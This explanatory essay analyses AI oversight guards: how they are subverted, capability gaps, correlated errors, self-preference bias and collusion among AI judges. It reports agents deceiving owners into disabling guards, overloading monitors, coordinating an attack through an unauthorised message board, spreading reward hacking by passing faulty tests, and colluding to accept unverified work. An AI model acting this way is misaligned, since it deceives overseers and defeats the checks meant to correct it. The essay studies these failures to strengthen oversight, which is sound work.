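The guard in this example applies its rules correctly, but the rules do not cover everything its principal wanted. Avizienis et al. call this a specification fault. The guard has not been subverted, though it would have been if the outsider had also shaped the agent's requests to mislead it.

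### Hard cases

Suppose a reviewer is about to block an agent from deleting some branches, and the agent shows it project records to support the claim that colleagues merged them last week. If the records are genuine and complete, the reviewer should change its verdict. This is not subversion, because the reviewer still serves its principal. But a bad argument can also be persuasive.

Courts have the same problem. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, write that a judge must be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate always wins. They gave language models the facts of 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed, and varied the quality of the advocates to see how much the verdicts changed. Developers could test a guard similarly by keeping the command and the facts the same and varying only how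 well the agent argues. If the verdict changes, the guard's judgment is open to subversion. Anthropic avoids the problem by hiding the agent's prose from its reviewer, but the reviewer then doesn't see good arguments either.

A guard retrained on the guarded system's own outputs is a less obvious case. A developer might update a monitor by training it to treat a coding agent's recent work as normal. If the agent has begun to overstep its instructions slightly, the new monitor will learn to accept that. The effect can compound over repeated updates. If each version tolerates 10% more than the one before, after ten updates the monitor will tolerate about 2.6 times as much as the original.

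If the agent would have behaved the same way without the developer retraining the monitor, the developer has made a bad decision, but nobody has subverted the monitor. If the agent behaved that way to make later monitors more lenient, or if its training rewarded it for that effect, this is subversion. The logs could look identical, but in both cases the developer can catch the drift by testing every new monitor on a set of cases that people have labelled and the agent cannot influence.

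An owner who overrules a guard is usually just correcting it. Avizienis et al. distinguish a deliberate shutdown by someone with the authority to order it from a failure, but they count administrators who exceed their rights among the possible intruders. For example, an employer that lifts its ban on posting files to an outside service is correcting the guard, but an engineer who removes the ban from the settings without permission is subverting it, even though the engineer is the agent's user.

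An owner's authority is not enough if the owner has been deceived. An owner who switches off a guard because the agent falsely reported that the guard was broken has approved the shutdown, but has not knowingly approved its effect. The owner also may not be the principal, or may be only one of several. A company that runs a guard on its customers' behalf can switch it off to save money, but that control does not amount to the customers' consent. The question of consent also arises if an owner changes whose preferences a guard protects.

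Finally, a guard may receive more reports than it can read. If it can read 1,000 an hour and 1,500 arrive, a third go unread. When the extra reports come from ordinary growth in use, the guard lacks capacity. When someone sends them to keep the guard busy, they are carrying out a denial-of-service attack, which Avizienis et al. class as malicious and which counts as subversion. The guard may be unable to tell the two cases apart, so it needs a safe response to both.

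A blocking guard can refuse any action it has not reviewed. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure in the model behind each of two reviewers, including errors and missing replies. In every case, the reviewer retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action. This prevents unreviewed actions, but it also lets anyone who can overload the guard stop the agent's work, and a frustrated owner may then switch the guard off.

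An advisory guard cannot hold anything back, but it can choose at random which reports to read, so the sender can't decide which ones the guard skips. If the guard reads two-thirds of them, it has about a 96% chance of reading at least one of three separate reports produced by the same incident.

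## Whether a guard must be as capable as the system it guards

A guard can have accurate evidence, intact instructions and staff who act on its reports, and still lose to a system that is better at the task. The guard is often the weaker system, because a developer has no trusted model as capable as its newest one, and because a guard that reviews every command has to be cheap to run. A weaker guard can still be useful. The warden, for example, protected many people from manipulative assistants that ran on a stronger model.

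### The argument from the capability gap

The pessimistic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A more capable system can foresee what a weaker guard will accept.
2. It can find harmful actions that the guard doesn't recognise as harmful.
3. The guard will therefore fail when it matters, because a system that intends harm will choose one of those actions.

The first premise is often true, but predicting an opponent's moves does not always help much. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs to play a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then answering each move with the number that makes the two add up to 5, which brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. An opponent of unlimited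 intelligence could predict every one of these moves and would still lose.

The argument relies mostly on its second premise, which holds when the harm depends on something the guard doesn't understand. Suppose an agent rewrites a payroll program so that it will underpay some staff when the tax year ends. A guard that doesn't know the tax rules will find nothing wrong with the code. But the premise fails when the guard permits only actions whose effects it can check completely. The shield on the hot water tank would restrain a superintelligent learner as well as a simple one, as long as the valve was the learner's only way to act and the model of the tank was correct.

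The conclusion also relies on the assumptions that the system intends harm and that one success is enough. If a harmful plan takes 20 steps and the guard has an independent 20% chance of spotting each one, the plan goes unnoticed only about 1% of the time. However, a capable system would look for 20 steps that the guard misses every time, so the conclusion still depends on whether such steps exist.

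### The circuit breaker

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis answered the argument by saying that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, only capable enough that the system cannot outwit or short-circuit it. Their example is a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the wiring and appliances it protects but is quite reliable. A person can also trip it in an emergency.

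A circuit breaker works because an overload shows up in one quantity, the current, and all the current passes through the breaker. It doesn't matter whether the current is running a kettle or a computer. Designers can use the same approach wherever harm has a simple, measurable sign. A daily spending limit, for instance, applies however persuasive an AI agent's reasons for spending more are.

A simple guard also cannot detect dangers it doesn't measure. A circuit breaker that trips at 16 amps will not react to a tenth of an amp passing through someone's body, which can be fatal. Preventing that takes a different device, which compares the current flowing out with the current coming back. Appliances also don't look for ways around a breaker, but an agent might get around a spending limit by splitting a purchase between two accounts, or do harm without spending anything. The analogy with a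 breaker therefore works for dangers that someone has already identified and can measure, but an agent with broad access can do harm in many other ways.

### When checking is easier than producing

A guard doesn't have to do the work itself, and checking work is often easier than producing it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-written proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI also published its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The program could never have found the proof, but its check doesn't depend on whether the system that found it is trustworthy.

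*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check what the formal statement says. A correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so people can examine it closely.

A proof is easy to check because it contains everything needed to settle the question. Guards usually have to decide whether an action is free of harm, which is harder. A single input that makes a program misbehave is enough to show that the program has a flaw, but to establish that it has none, the guard has to consider everything the program could do. One solution is to require the more capable system to supply a proof that its program obeys a stated rule, and to have the guard reject the program if the proof fails the check.

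For most open-ended research, a guard needs to know nearly as much about the subject as the agent it oversees. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new training method makes models safer, and it reports that the method does. A guard can rerun the code and check the arithmetic, but it will have more trouble telling whether the agent left out unfavourable experiments, chose a poor measure of safety or ignored a better explanation. There is no list of rules for these judgments, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

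Many tasks lie between these extremes, and a guard that is weaker in general can still be strong at one kind of check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have used feedback from small, specialised verifiers to improve a strong language model in some respect. A small program that only looks for leaked passwords may do that job better than a large general-purpose model.

### What computability theory rules out

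A separate argument says that no guard could be good enough, whatever its capability. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base it on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The argument about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose a guard can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.
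2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful if T stops.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so the guard's verdict on the new program also reveals whether T stops.
4. The guard could then solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So no such guard exists.

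Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that a superintelligent system could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on a gap in capability. A guard far more intelligent than the system it guards would face the same limit, and a very simple program could defeat that guard. If the theorem made oversight hopeless, it would make oversight of ordinary software hopeless too.

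*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers deal with particular ones. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs and is easier to verify.

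Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be so restricted. CSER concedes that a program's effects may be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice. The remaining disagreement is about engineering, which the theorem cannot settle.

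The theorem also depends on a strict definition of containment. The guard has to stop the system when there is reason to predict harm, and must allow it to act "otherwise". In other words, it may make no misses and raise no false alarms. A cautious guard gives up the second requirement:

- If the guard can establish before a deadline that an action is harmless, the action goes ahead.
- In every other case, the guard refuses it.

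Given the program in step 2, this guard would try to find out whether T stops, and would refuse the program if it had no answer by the deadline. If T never stops, the program was harmless and the refusal was a false alarm. Turing's result doesn't rule out such a guard, because the guard doesn't have to decide every case.

The deadline also resolves an objection from Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, he says people would not know whether the containment program was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it, which would make the program unusable. With a deadline, this uncertainty does no harm as long as the guarded system cannot act while it waits.

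A guard that watches the program run may not need to predict anything. It could let T run for any length of time and stop the program just before the harmful step. "Never take this step" is one of Schneider's safety properties, so such a guard can enforce it. The guard does need to predict if it can't recognise the harmful step when it comes, or if that step releases another program somewhere the guard can't watch.

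Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions to deciding whether a machine is harmful are possible, but say that, at best, a small error rate will remain. A cautious guard with sound checks can limit those errors to rejecting harmless machines.

### What caution costs

A guard can be cautious by refusing everything, so the value of its caution depends on how much harmless work it can clear. Small gaps in what it can verify add up over a long task. If a task has 20 harmless steps and the guard has the same independent chance of verifying each one, the chance of finishing the task without a refusal is that chance raised to the 20th power.

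| Share of harmless steps the guard can verify | Harmless 20-step tasks that finish without a refusal |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 80% | 1% |

An agent can sometimes find another route after a refusal, as Claude Code does. But a cautious guard will most often refuse the steps it doesn't understand, and those are often the reason for using a more capable system. As the capability gap grows, the guard can remain just as safe, but it increasingly limits the stronger system to what the guard can follow, which gives the owner more reason to relax the rules.

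A cautious guard must also detect when it has failed to verify something. A proof checker always can, because a proof either follows the rules or doesn't. A language model can be confident and wrong, like the jury of models that failed to recognise most of the incorrect security analyses. If told to refuse whatever seems unclear, such a guard would miss fewer harmful actions, but it would still pass any that seemed clearly safe.

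*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to set the degree of caution from data. It combines methods for making agents act conservatively with conformal techniques, which use past cases to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set rate. The resulting protocol has formal guarantees for agents that act over many steps. Such guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble past ones, but a system looking for the guard's weak points would have an incentive to produce cases that differ from them.

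### A cryptographic limit on weaker filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are language models for which no filter much faster than the model can reliably block harmful requests while accepting ordinary ones. A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but takes a certain amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Ball and colleagues call the behavior of the models in their proof contrived. The theorem therefore shows that a much faster filter can't protect every possible model, but it doesn't establish how well one would protect a model in use today.

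Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. The original design relies on arithmetic with RSA numbers, which are products of two large primes and are also used in encryption. Some newer designs rely on lattices, regular patterns of points in hundreds of dimensions. Complexity theory and cryptography both changed greatly in late 2026, so the assumption that these puzzles exist may need rechecking.

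The theorem never relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis doesn't overturn it. The new methods for 3-SAT are also far from practical. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. The refutation also doesn't show that P equals NP, which would mean that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A proof that P equals NP would be a far greater threat to cryptography and to the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one.

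The results on lattices matter more. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity, much faster than expected as the problems grow. Other researchers had used OpenAI's refutation to attack structured lattices slightly faster on ordinary computers. But Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its findings strengthen the theory behind them. If anything, there would now be more reason to trust a time-lock puzzle that used only unstructured lattices.

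Even for structured lattices, the danger is a long way off. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speedup appears only at sizes much larger than those in use. Ben-Sasson (2026) agrees in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that there is no immediate threat, but recommends having alternatives ready.

The security of RSA is less certain. Ball and colleagues noted that a quantum computer would break the RSA design. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to newer encryption, although no one is known to have "cracked" today's systems. Until those findings are public, outsiders can't tell whether they affect the puzzle. So the published results of 2026 do not refute the assumption, but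 they weaken the case for some versions of it. If every version failed, this proof against weak filters would fail too, but that would not show that weak filters work.

Ball and colleagues also ask, about Scientist AI, why anyone would use the untrusted system if its guard has to be just as intelligent. There would be little reason to if the trusted system were as capable, as fast and as cheap to run. But a guard may be as good as an agent at judging actions without being as good at choosing them. It may also need much less computing power, as OpenAI's monitoring does. And a trusted model that is too slow to do all the work may still be fast enough to check it.

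### Measuring the effect of the gap

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how much a difference in capability matters. They modelled oversight as a game in which an opponent, which they called Houdini, tries to defeat a guard. Up to 14 language models played both roles in each of four games.

| Game | The guard's task | What happened with more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers have to work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improved, guards faster |
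| Debate | A judge has to decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved on most question sets, debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer has to spot a hidden flaw that another model put into a program | Both sides improved, opponents faster |
| Wargames | A monitor has to stop a company's AI from escaping in a simulated story | Monitors improved, opponents hardly changed |

From the results, the researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as guard and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the chance of winning:

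P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

A guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One that is 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat in models too weak to play it, rise with capability, and level off once a model plays as well as possible. The counting game followed this pattern. Once both players have found its winning strategy, the more intelligent one has no further advantage.

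Backdoor Code offers some evidence against the pessimistic argument's second premise. More capable opponents won more often because they were more likely to produce a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder for the guards to spot than those from weaker models. Even the strongest opponents beat the weakest guards only about half the time.

The estimates for a larger gap are much less encouraging. They assume the best available strategy, which may use a chain of successively stronger guards.

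| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points more capable |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimated rates generally fell further against even stronger opponents.

These rates are poor forecasts of how often a real guard would fail. Nobody observed them directly. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a gap of only 274 points, so the figures for 400 points come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data and assuming that skill never levels off. The games were also simple, and the models played their parts because a prompt told them to. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far behind the models companies now use as agents.

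By the Elo formula, a guard must be rated about 800 points above its opponent at a particular oversight game to win 99% of the time, and about 1,200 points above to win 99.9% of the time. A guard with less general capability than its opponent can have such a lead only if the game heavily favours guards. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight that favour the guard this heavily, and in which added capability helps the guard more than the opponent.

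In the AI Security Institute's more recent sandbox tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 got past the weakest protections far more often than earlier models did, which suggests that capability can help the opponent a great deal.

Developers can also narrow the gap by giving the overseer help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people worked on difficult tasks with an unreliable AI assistant. Together they did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. The assistant made mistakes but was not instructed to deceive anyone, so people could benefit from its good answers without having to outwit it.

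## Shared errors and collusion between guard and guarded system

A developer whose guard is too weak can add a second guard, or build the guard from the same model as the agent so that it is equally capable. Both remedies are much less effective if the guards tend to fail on the same cases as each other or as the agent.

Suppose a coding agent writes a login page that stores passwords without encrypting them, and the guard approves it. If neither knows that this is unsafe, they share an error. If the guard can spot the danger but judges the code too kindly because it resembles code the guard would have written, it is being lenient. If it recognises the danger but keeps quiet because it and the agent are pursuing something the principal doesn't want, the two are colluding. These failures need different remedies. Better security training would correct the shared error but might do nothing about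 collusion.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

If two guards each miss a share m of harmful actions, the chance that both miss the same action is

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Two guards that each miss 10% will both miss 1% if they are independent. If the correlation is 0.5, they will both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. The second guard should have removed nine-tenths of the misses and instead removes fewer than half.

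| Correlation | Both guards miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column also applies to an agent and its guard. Suppose each fails to recognise 10% of security flaws, and the agent leaves a flaw in its code whenever it fails to recognise it. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the guard will miss 55% of the flaws the agent leaves in, compared with 10% of flaws in general. A guard's miss rate on a broad set of flaws can therefore be far lower than its miss rate on the flaws left by the agent it oversees.

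Larger panels have the same problem. If k guards have an average correlation of ρ, their combined votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred guards are worth less than two independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with those of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8%. The majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have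 been right about 94% of the time.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of the 100 people, so on disputed sentences the models may have shared a reasonable interpretation. But Kohli also found that the judges' votes were worth about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

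Using models from different families reduces shared errors somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. The errors of judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt. The whole panel was still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Using a different kind of model may not be enough either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

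### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity changes as models improve. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers used a measure that subtracts this agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

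The two guards that each miss 10% of cases would agree 82% of the time by chance, because both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. If they both miss the same 5.5% of cases, they agree 91% of the time, and their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and the probability they give each option.

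Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33% of the time.

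Making both the agent and the guard more capable can improve safety less than their separate error rates suggest if their errors also become more correlated. If each fails on 10% of cases with a correlation of 0.2, they fail together on 2.8%. If better versions each fail on 5% but the correlation rises to 0.5, they still fail together on 2.6%.

Nobody has established why the mistakes converge. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend, and that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Both studies used mainly multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so they don't show how closely the errors of today's coding agents correlate with those of their reviewers.

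Differences between models are also useful when one trains another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. A weaker supervisor can teach a stronger model more when it knows things the stronger model doesn't.

### Leniency towards similar systems

In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

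Shared errors can make an AI judge appear to favour a related model. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself, even if it doesn't recognise the other model as related or apply a more lenient standard to it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing how different judges rate the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. All eight models favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, the advantage was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, so hiding the names does not remove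 it.

AI judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because they prefer familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of openly available models, with no judge rating its own answers. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from other judges. Judges also found each word or word piece in their own family's answers about twice as predictable. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

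Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or later in the conversation where the action had been taken. The models often rated the same action better in the original conversation. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve unsafe code. Labelling the action as the model's own work in a new conversation had little effect.

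The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just produced, and weak or absent when it rated work by people or other models. Developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the problem. Asking an agent at the end of its own session whether what it did was safe is poor oversight. A separate reviewer, like the one in Claude Code, at least judges the action in a fresh context.

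More capable judges are not necessarily fairer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers of roughly equal quality, one of them their own. The stronger models were often no less biased than the weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Two AI judges had decided which answers were of equal quality, so the comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the judges it tests. But *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond on matters of child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient toward models from their own family. Leniency is common enough to test for, but a developer can't assume that a particular guard has it.

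Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of giving an overall verdict. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% and required only a change to the prompt.

### METR's AI analysts

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to tell shared errors from collusion. The agents had coordinated their attack through an unauthorised message board, and METR relied on other agents to read the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents reading the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under study. Nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.

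METR found that its analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records they were reading. One analyst described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. A second analyst reviewed the case for METR and suggested that the first might have made the act sound too serious. One of its reasons was that the agent had received approval from the message board. But the board consisted of other agents, which had no authority to approve anything.

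This second check made the account even less accurate. A person reading only the summaries would have seen two analysts broadly agree and might have taken that as confirmation.

METR worried that such summaries made the agents' reasoning seem more innocent than it was and might also exaggerate the agents' skill and coordination. The analysts also made ordinary mistakes. One overlooked a lot of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

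METR noticed no case in which an analyst lied, but was not confident that it would have detected one. It noted that reading the records might have made collusion with other agents more salient to the analysts. A simpler explanation is that an analyst may adopt an agent's viewpoint after reading enough of its reasoning, whichever model wrote it. Giving the same records to models from several companies would help to distinguish this effect from leniency towards related models, and adding human-written records of similar misconduct would help further.

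### Cheating that spreads between agents

Approval from other agents can also affect what an agent does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test.

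In most experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of code that their teammates had submitted. The record usually said whether an automatic check had accepted each submission. Vaid varied what was in the record and counted how many agents cheated. The following results come from several experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
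|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had almost always rejected it | 34% |

The last row is the most relevant to guards. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers but approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it showed little sign of leniency. However, the rejected code stayed in the record, where other workers could learn from it, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat also cheated.

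Vaid suggests two reasons why cheating spreads. Agents see an accepted cheat as a sign that the team allows cheating, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The cheat also gives them working code for a test that no honest solution can pass. The code alone has some effect, since agents copied even rejected cheats, but acceptance makes cheating spread much more.

Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the record was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents that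 cheated was 12% after three rounds.

Warnings worked best when they came early. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record did not show whether an earlier cheat had been accepted, but 82% did when the record showed that it had been. A guard that accepts one bad piece of work can therefore make later warnings less effective.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on another problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule.

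These numbers may not hold for other models or tasks. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents used one model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the results undermine a common assumption in calculations about oversight, that one agent's misconduct is independent of another's. If agents share a record, one cheat that a guard misses may be followed by many more of the same kind.

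### What it takes to buy a supervisor

Agents can copy a cheat without making a deal with anyone. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, the economist Jean Tirole argued that deals between a supervisor and the person being supervised can greatly reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation.

The model has three parties. A principal employs an agent to do some work and a supervisor to find out how the agent is doing. The supervisor may discover something the agent wants to hide, and the agent can offer a secret payment for silence. In a later version, from 1992, part of any secret payment is lost, for instance because the two have to disguise it. An example shows how much the principal then has to offer:

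1. Concealing the evidence is worth 100 to the agent, so the agent will pay up to 100.
2. If 30% of any secret payment is lost, at most 70 reaches the supervisor.
3. Honest reporting must therefore be worth at least 70 to the supervisor, or the agent can outbid the principal.

In general,

reward for honesty ≥ (1 − share of the payment lost) × value of concealment to the agent

The principal can raise the reward, make secret payments harder or reduce what the agent gains from concealment. If the principal cut that gain from 100 to 40, a reward of 28 would be enough.

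The main complication in the original model is that a supervisor may dislike risk. A large bonus for finding evidence is then less attractive than a steady salary, because there may be no evidence to find. The principal has to balance preventing bribery against protecting the supervisor's income. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) showed that this trade-off can explain why payments lose value in transfer, a loss that the 1992 version assumed and the original model did not.

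A supervisor can also take money to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover both this and payments to misreport findings. Someone investigating an AI guard would see the difference in its records, because a guard that hides its findings has still read the evidence, while one that has stopped looking may have made no findings.

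Adding supervisors makes bribery more expensive. If three supervisors all find the same evidence and any of them can expose the agent, the agent has to bribe all three. If the bribes they receive can total at most 70, offering each supervisor a reward of a little over 23 for exposing the agent is enough to make the bribery fail. This assumes that the supervisors bargain separately and that nobody can win over all three with one offer.

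The comparison with AI fails because models are not paid. The reward in training is a signal that a program uses to adjust the model, not money the model can keep or spend. Training has also usually ended by the time a guard starts work. A developer therefore can't calculate that honesty must be worth 70 to a guard and pay it 71.

The lack of payment could make collusion either harder or easier. A guard with no goals can't be bribed, but if a guard and an agent happened to have the same goal, the guard would benefit directly from the concealment. The agent would not need to transfer anything to the guard, so nothing would be lost in the transfer. Tirole's model assumes that the two have separate interests and have to bargain, which may not be true of two copies of the same AI model.

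### Collusion after the reward has gone

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether removing an incentive ends collusion between language models. Pairs of agents checked each other's code over repeated rounds. A rule allowed them to accept a partner's work only if they had received its complete log, but their messages were too short to hold one, so the only way to obey was to reject everything. The agents earned points for correct verdicts on each other's work, and accepting usually earned points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted.

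After a pair of agents had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved their history and continued from it under different conditions. Once the agents found out that the reward had stopped, pairs still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on which of three AI models they used. In Tirole's model, a deal should end when it no longer benefits anyone. Here the agents seemed to have learned from their shared history that a summary was good enough.

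Replacing one agent helped only when there was no reward. In that case, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, although its partner often still did. When the reward continued and the newcomer used a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the collusion every time.

"Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour, because the agents were ignoring a rule that made their job impossible. When Cahyono made room for complete logs, the agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, so they had not become willing to pass work they could see was bad. The experiment is better evidence of how a shared habit survives than of agents plotting against their principal.

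### Drexler's case for diverse systems

The researcher Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent collusion even if they can't trust any individual system. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats the argument from a 2019 report on very capable question-answering systems. Drexler says that whether such systems could cooperate against people depends on how people arrange them, whereas many writers had assumed that they inevitably would.

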